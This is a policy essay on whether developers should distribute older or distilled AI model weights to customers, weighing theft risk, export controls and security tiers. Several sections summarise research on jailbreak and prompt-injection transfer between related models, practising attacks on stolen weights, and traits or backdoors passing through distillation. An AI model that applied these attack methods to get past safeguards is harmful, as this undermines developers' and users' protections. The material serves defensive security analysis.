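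Weights also contain evidence of a model's ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models' weights after removing the structure that similar training produces even in unrelated models. On small test models, including GPT-2, its score perfectly separated true descendants from unrelated models, even after fine-tuning or compression. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) checks ancestry by reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. A thief could use such methods to discover that a closed model was built from a public one, as Mistral's leaked miqu was. But the thief can't compare the stolen weights with those of the hosted successor. The developer has both sets of weights and can use the comparison to show that a suspicious model descends from its own.

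None of this gives a thief the training code, the reinforcement learning tasks or the lessons of failed experiments. That fits RAND's finding that such know-how is rarely in any single file. Premise 6 mostly holds for training methods.

### Training data

Training data could be more valuable, because good examples are expensive to collect and developers can reuse them for several generations of models. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of it someone could reconstruct. The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, then searched a large collection of public text for a substitute for those examples, guided only by the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

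Training on any text pushes the weights in some direction. The researchers calculated this push for each public text and selected 1,000 texts whose combined push best matched the change that had actually happened. If θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned weights and g(x) the push from text x, they looked for the set of texts with the largest value of:

sum of g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the selected texts. The table compares the results with those from random public texts and from the true data. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so lower is better.

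| Test | Random texts | Selected texts | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judging film reviews as good or bad (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web text with Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The method finds texts that work similarly in training, not the developer's own documents. In the Llama test, the selected texts resembled the true data hardly more than the random ones did. A working substitute could still save a rival some of the effort of working out what to train on.

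The thief also needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, which a developer has no reason to distribute. But if the developer makes each version by training the last one further, a thief who copies two versions might be able to use the older one as a partial substitute. It is uncertain whether the method would work on a commercial model, since these experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters and far less fine-tuning data than commercial models use.

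A model can also repeat passages it memorised from its training data. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, gave models the first 50 tokens of passages from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters did so for 0.33% of passages, and a model from the OLMo-2 family did so for 8.90%. If the developer trained the newer model on the same text, these passages are part of its training data too. But the test supplied the real opening words, which a thief would have to guess.

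### Attacks that carry over

An attacker with a stolen copy of the older model can search for jailbreaks without the developer noticing thousands of failed attempts. The attacker can then try the successful ones on the newer hosted model.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much ancestry affects whether a jailbreak carries over from one model to another. They started with 75 models that other researchers had pretrained in separate runs, three on each of 25 collections of text. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers called a jailbreak reliable against a model if at least 90% of the model's answers were not refusals.

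| What the two models share | Correlation between their failure rates on each prompt | Reliable jailbreaks that were also reliable on the other model | Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Only the training text | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Most of the drop came from using a separate pretraining run, and also changing the training text made little further difference. Even repeating a run from the same starting weights, with the text in the same order, produced a model that broke on noticeably different prompts.

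But a new training run gave only modest protection. The most effective prompts on one model worked nearly as often on the others, so an attacker who could try several would probably find one that worked. These models had 1 billion parameters and nearly identical safety training, so jailbreaks probably transferred between them more easily than they would between commercial models. The automatic judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit corrected to 28%.

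A thief could use the same effect to investigate the hosted model's ancestry. Using a model's responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues identified its pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. They showed this only for models that had gone through the same kind of post-training, so the method may fail on a successor with different safety training.

Attacks on frontier models carry over less evenly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. They reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken weaker models seldom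 worked on Opus:

| Model the attack had already broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1 to 5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% |

The attacks may have carried over from Sonnet to Opus because the two models belong to the same family. But Sonnet was also among the most robust models, so the attacks that broke it may have been better. Attacks that broke Claude Haiku 4.5, a less robust model from the same family, had success rates of no more than 10% on Opus.

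This asymmetry works against a thief if the stolen model is less robust than its successor, as older models often are. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on Llama and GPT models and found that they were generally less effective on newer ones. In the competition's reruns, 45% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks were designed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

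Successive models can share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were open to similar attacks, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Attackers can already practise on open-weight models, so a stolen older model helps them only to the extent that its similarity to the newer model makes the practice more realistic. Among Chang's models, the share of reliable jailbreaks that carried over was about 16 percentage points higher when the practice model came from the same pretraining run as the target than when it was unrelated. The thief also can't practise against any separate filters around the hosted model, and the developer can improve those filters without retraining the model.

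### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pick up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model, told to love cats, continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

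Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting weights. They also gave a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both began from the same weights. This could matter for theft because an old model and its successor may share starting weights. If so, a stolen copy of the old model trained on the new model's answers might pick up more from them than an unrelated model would, including traits that are not apparent in the text.

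Later work shows that a shared start helps but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeats the number experiment with small Pythia models and compares each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Typical gain in those runs (percentage points) |
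|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Related models had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A developer distilling its own model has these probabilities, but a thief using a hosted service would normally see only the text.

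The effect may also be too fragile to be much use to a thief. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% without any instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues got the effect when training all the weights of a small model, so its limits are still in dispute.

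Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites studies in which models also passed on backdoors (hidden triggers for a behaviour) and the ability to imitate a small random network to other models. These results are still far from showing that a thief could acquire a skill such as hacking from unrelated text.

### A small distilled model or an older large one

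Suppose a developer can distribute either an older large model or a small model distilled from its newest one, and both are as capable as the best models were a year ago. Both have a distribution lag of 12 months, but a thief would learn different things from each.

The small model probably exposes less training data. Borkar and colleagues distilled their 12-billion-parameter Pythia model into a 1.4-billion-parameter model and trained another small model on the same text without distillation. The distilled model memorised 0.07% of passages, compared with 0.17% for the ordinary small model and 0.33% for the large one. Of 1,955 passages that the large model memorised and the ordinary small one did not, the distilled model memorised only 18.

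Distillation does not eliminate the risk. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that a student can learn things its teacher memorised even if they are missing from the student's training data. The distillation method also matters. Borkar and colleagues found that students trained on a teacher's written answers inherited 2.7 times as many of its memorised passages as students trained on its probabilities.

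A distilled model also doesn't have to contain any of the newest model's weights. Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test grouped distilled models with unrelated ones. The developer loses this advantage if it makes the small model by cutting down the large one, or starts both from the same pretrained weights. An older large model from the same pretraining run as the newest one is the worst choice in this respect, because a thief would get the newest model's foundation.

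The drawback of distillation is that it makes the small model more useful for practicing attacks on the large one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts internally. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all highly similar models.

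They then trained three student models by distillation, using only the answers that teacher models from other families gave to harmless questions. Distilling Google's Gemma 2 27B into Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three cases, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. A developer that distributes a model distilled from its newest one therefore gives attackers a better stand-in for the newest model.

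Attackers can also make a stand-in for the hosted model themselves by distilling from it, if the developer doesn't catch them. *JailMeter* notes that small models often fail to follow the instructions in complicated jailbreaks, so a small model may be a poor one to practise them on.

On this evidence, the small distilled model is usually safer to distribute than an older large model, especially if its developer pretrained it separately. The older model may be safer if it comes from a pretraining run the developer no longer uses and the main worry is attacks on the hosted model. No one appears to have compared the two directly, but a developer could do so with its own models. It could collect jailbreaks that work on each candidate and count how many also work on its newest model, with and without the hosted version's filters.

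## Lag as a deliberate policy

Many distributed models lag behind their developers' newest ones for reasons unrelated to theft. Limited memory keeps phone models small, a shortage of processors can delay an installation, and export law can keep a model out of a country. A deliberate security policy would instead base the lag on what a thief could gain from stealing the model.

### Who holds models back, and why

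Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer releasing its strongest models in stages, but these are hosted models. It kept Mythos from the public in April 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). In June it publicly released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with added safeguards. Mythos itself still requires approval. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announces access to Mythos 5.2 for US public-sector security teams that pass a verification programme.

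Customers received no weights at any of these stages. Staged access limits misuse, but it would not help if someone copied the weights from Anthropic's servers. It also disadvantages those left out. Some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, accept that it delays useful innovations and divides the world into AI haves and have-nots.

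According to reports cited by HSF Kramer, the US government also asked OpenAI to stage access to GPT-5.6 by offering it first to a small group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns.

xAI and Meta have discussed holding back weights, in the context of open release. In February 2025, xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company would publish the weights of each model once its successor was mature. That August it published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year. This practice produces a long lag, but the timing depends on when the successor is ready, with no test of what someone could do with the older model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did give a safety reason in July 2025, when he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open as AI approached superintelligence. He set no number of months.

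No developer appears to have published a rule that the models it places on customers' premises must be older than the ones it hosts. AWS's on-site customers get new Claude models without a delay, except for Fable, which is available only in some countries. Cornelißen reports that AWS and Anthropic decide which countries get access but gives no reason for their choice. Export law and scarce hardware are both possible explanations. Amazon says that surging demand has constrained the supply of dedicated AI computing.

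### Eighteen days without the newest models

In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic's customers back to older models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities.

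According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched both models off worldwide. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew all the controls, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company.

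Even this short interruption weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. Customers also could not plan for the interruption. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

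The letter was legally unusual because it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that foreign use of software on US servers was not an export, as long as the users could not download it. Sending software abroad, however, has always counted as an export. A government would therefore probably find it easier to justify imposing a lag on distributed models than on hosted ones.

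### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had already written something close to a lag rule. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

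The control applied to closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Exporting these models' weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally grant it for a list of allied countries and refuse it for all others, according to the National Law Review.

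Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if their training had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* notes. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* adds that the rule measured "less powerful" by training computation too. If C is the number of calculations used to train a closed model, and C_open is the number used for the most advanced published one, the closed model needed a licence if:

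C > max(10²⁶, C_open)

Suppose the most advanced open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. A company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence, but would have needed one for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶. The threshold would have risen whenever someone published a larger model. This puts premise 3 into legal form, because it removes the licence requirement for a closed model once a thief could download an open one that is supposedly as good.

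The exemption had no effect at first. Meta's largest open model was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well below the fixed threshold, so the control already didn't cover closed models trained with fewer.

Training computation is also an unreliable guide to what a thief gains. A small model distilled from a frontier model may be ahead of every open model despite having taken far less computation to train, and the rule would have allowed its export without a licence. A closed model trained inefficiently two years earlier might still have needed a licence, even if a newer open model did everything better and took less computation to train.

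BIS also exempted closed models built from open ones, as Mistral's leaked miqu was, unless their further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations or 25% of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

### Security conditions for weights abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let companies from the allied countries store controlled weights in many other countries without a licence if they met its security requirements. They needed guards or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response time, server rooms without windows, vetted staff and a programme to detect dishonest insiders. The weights also had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used.

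The rule also limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to set a maximum output rate for every connection through which someone could reach the weights. If the weights could escape through it within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had thoroughly reviewed. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, that works out at:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

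This is about 1 megabit per second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection. The same calculation gives 48 bytes per second for Apple's 0.75-gigabyte phone model, although the rule did not cover models that small. A thief who could compress the large model 16 to 100 times could send it at 1 megabit per second in about two to 11 days, so a careful operator would have to base the calculation on the compressed size.

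AWS's first named on-site customers, in Turkey and Brazil, show how this might have worked. Neither country was on the list of allies. BIS would normally have refused to let Anthropic hand controlled weights to the Turkish bank. As an American company running the machines itself, AWS could perhaps have kept the same weights in the bank's building if it met the security conditions. The rule combined a lag with tiers of security, so that weights no better than the freely available ones could go anywhere and stronger ones needed protection.

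### What the United States controls in late 2026

BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, it announced that it would rescind the rule, and it did so on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule also removes the export category for model weights. The United States therefore no longer has a standing licence requirement written for weights, although sanctions and general export rules still apply. The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter, as it did to Anthropic.

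The new rule controls the hardware instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Brazilian customer that buys its own server may therefore face more paperwork than one that lets AWS install and run the machines. The rule could push customers towards arrangements that leave the vendor with more control, although it sets no conditions on the age or strength of the model.

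The government also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Open-weight models appear to be outside it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models.

A future government that wanted to license weights would also face a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from published weights only if they act at the right points.

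### Chip factories and export tanks

For decades, governments have kept exports behind the best domestic technology. In late 2025, officials in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, described an "N-2" rule that requires its manufacturers' overseas factories to use technology at least two generations behind the best at home. A generation of chips lasts two or three years, so the rule keeps those factories several years behind.

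Arms exporters often sell weaker versions of their weapons. The United States has sold Abrams tanks abroad without the depleted-uranium armour that its own army uses, and the Soviet Union exported simplified versions of its tanks. These export models could be newly built and still lack the features the seller most wanted to protect. An AI developer would do something similar by distributing a recent model whose training data had been filtered to remove hazardous biology.

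The comparison fails mainly because weights cost nothing to copy. An enemy who captures a tank would need a factory to build more. A spy who steals the plans of a chip factory would still need very pure materials, experienced engineers, and machines that only a few companies can make. Someone who steals weights needs suitable processors to run them, but can copy the file without limit and give it to anyone.

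Sellers of tanks and factories also keep some influence after a sale because their customers need spare parts and maintenance, which stolen weights don't require. New AI models also come out much more often than new generations of chips, so a model two generations old might trail the newest by less than a year, whereas Taiwan's rule can keep a foreign factory behind for longer than most AI models stay in use.

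### Security that depends on what a model can do

A developer can test a model's abilities to decide how well to protect it, instead of choosing a model by its age. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The measures aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing the weights, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

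The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. It requires safeguards even during development for models that reach the more serious "Critical" level.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's five security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. According to the earlier assessment of customers' sites, a bank's data centre could probably meet level 2, might meet level 3 and would almost certainly fail level 4. A developer that followed these recommendations could therefore install a model skilled at hacking at a customer's site, but not one that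 could automate AI research.

A capability rule covers harms for which a model's age is a poor guide. A model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous a year later, and the rule keeps it protected. But the rule depends on testing that detects the dangerous ability before a thief finds it. AISI's hacking results showed that a test with a small token budget can miss much of what a model can do.

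A capability rule can also stay in force too long. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, protecting the closed model no longer keeps that ability from criminals, but the customer still pays for the protection. A developer could therefore protect the model strictly until open models match it on that skill, then relax the protection. This would combine the capability rule with the idea behind the Diffusion Rule's exemption, but would compare models by tests of dangerous skills instead of by training computation.

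### What each policy costs

A developer could also make the hardware secure enough to protect the weights from a customer who opens the server, or decline to distribute its closed models. The table compares the drawbacks of the four policies.

| Policy | Customers | Defenders | Countries without their own strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribute only models that match the best open ones | Keep their data on site, but get little more ability than a free model offers | Those who need a local copy wait months for the best tools | Get an older model on their own soil |
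| Tie security to capability | Can have the newest model if their site qualifies, but pay for guards and audits | Well-protected sites get the best tools, while most hospitals do not | Depend on having a site that meets the standard |
| Strengthen the hardware | Can have the newest model, probably at a higher price | Can use the best tools locally once such hardware exists | Get the newest model, but a foreign vendor still controls the keys |
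| Distribute nothing | Must use a hosted service or an open-weight model | Disconnected networks get no closed model | Depend on access that another government can interrupt |

The last policy protects best against theft from customers, but it would push many of them to open-weight models. That would do the public little harm if those models are safe enough for the purpose, but more if, for instance, a hospital ends up with a weaker model for finding flaws in its own systems.

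Countries without strong models of their own have another reason to want local copies. HSF Kramer warns foreign businesses that a change in US policy could suddenly cut off American AI tools they rely on. A local installation only partly reduces this risk because, as Cornelißen points out, AWS and Anthropic still decide what runs in an AI Factory, and an export ban could affect it too. He concludes that organisations that must be able to operate without their supplier need open-weight models. A long lag would strengthen the case for open-weight models, since an older closed model would offer such a country little advantage over them to justify depending on a foreign supplier.

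More secure hardware would avoid most of these drawbacks, but it would have to withstand attacks that Intel and AMD currently exclude from their security promises. Even if the first machines withstood those attacks, a developer would need several years of outside testing to know how much to trust the hardware.

### Whether a voluntary lag survives competition

A developer that holds back its newest model for six months risks losing sales, because customers can easily see how old a model is. It also can't demonstrate the benefit, since a theft that the lag made less harmful may never become known. Amazon advertises access to Claude's "most intelligent models" in AWS's on-site offer, which suggests there is commercial pressure against such a lag.

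Capability rules face the same pressure. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment and it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind notes that its measures protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

A law would remove some of the pressure by binding all the developers in a country, but such a law is hard to keep in place. The US government announced that it would abandon the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to publish their weights, as they do now.

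### What one developer's restraint achieves

A thief looking for a certain ability can take it from whichever developer protects it least. Suppose developers A and B both reach a given level in the same month. Each distributes its model after a lag of D months, and a thief then needs t months to steal it. With an open-weight lag of O months, the thief has the ability after:

min(O, D_A + t_A, D_B + t_B) months

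If the open-weight lag is six months, A waits four months to distribute its model, and its protection holds for one month, a thief gets the model in month five. But if B distributes an equivalent model at once and its protection holds for two months, the thief has that model in month two. Without the wait, the thief would have had A's model in month one, so the wait delayed the danger to the public by only one month.

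The calculation assumes that the thief can attack either company and that their models are interchangeable. A's lag does more good if A is well ahead of B, because nobody can then steal the same ability elsewhere. The public benefits most when the company furthest ahead waits, but that company probably also has the most sales to lose. A lag can still protect any developer's own business, since a rival who steals from B doesn't get A's weights or clues about A's next model.

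### Lag as one layer of protection

A developer might also use a model's age as an excuse to protect it poorly. Lighter security makes sense when open-weight models already match the distributed one on every dangerous skill. The leak of miqu showed that the developer having a better model is not reason enough. The developer should protect an old model almost as carefully as its newest one if the two share pretrained weights.

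Lag and security can each make up for a shortfall in the other. If the open-weight lag is six months, a developer could remove the thief's head start by waiting six months to distribute a model, or by waiting two months and then protecting the weights for another four. The second option gives customers a model four months newer.

But that protection may not last as long the second time. A thief who spent four months learning to break into one kind of server might copy the next version in two weeks. With a distribution lag of two months, the thief's head start would then rise from zero to three and a half months. Replacing the hardware at every site could take years, but the developer can lengthen the lag with its next release. It will only know to do so if it discovers the theft, so this defence also depends on monitoring.

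The lag could also vary by site. A developer might first give each new customer a model that offers a thief no head start, then install newer ones as the site passes inspections. Nuclear laboratories could start with the newest model, as Los Alamos did, while a bank that leases space in a shared building might wait longer. Customers would then have a reason to improve their security, because they would get a better model sooner.
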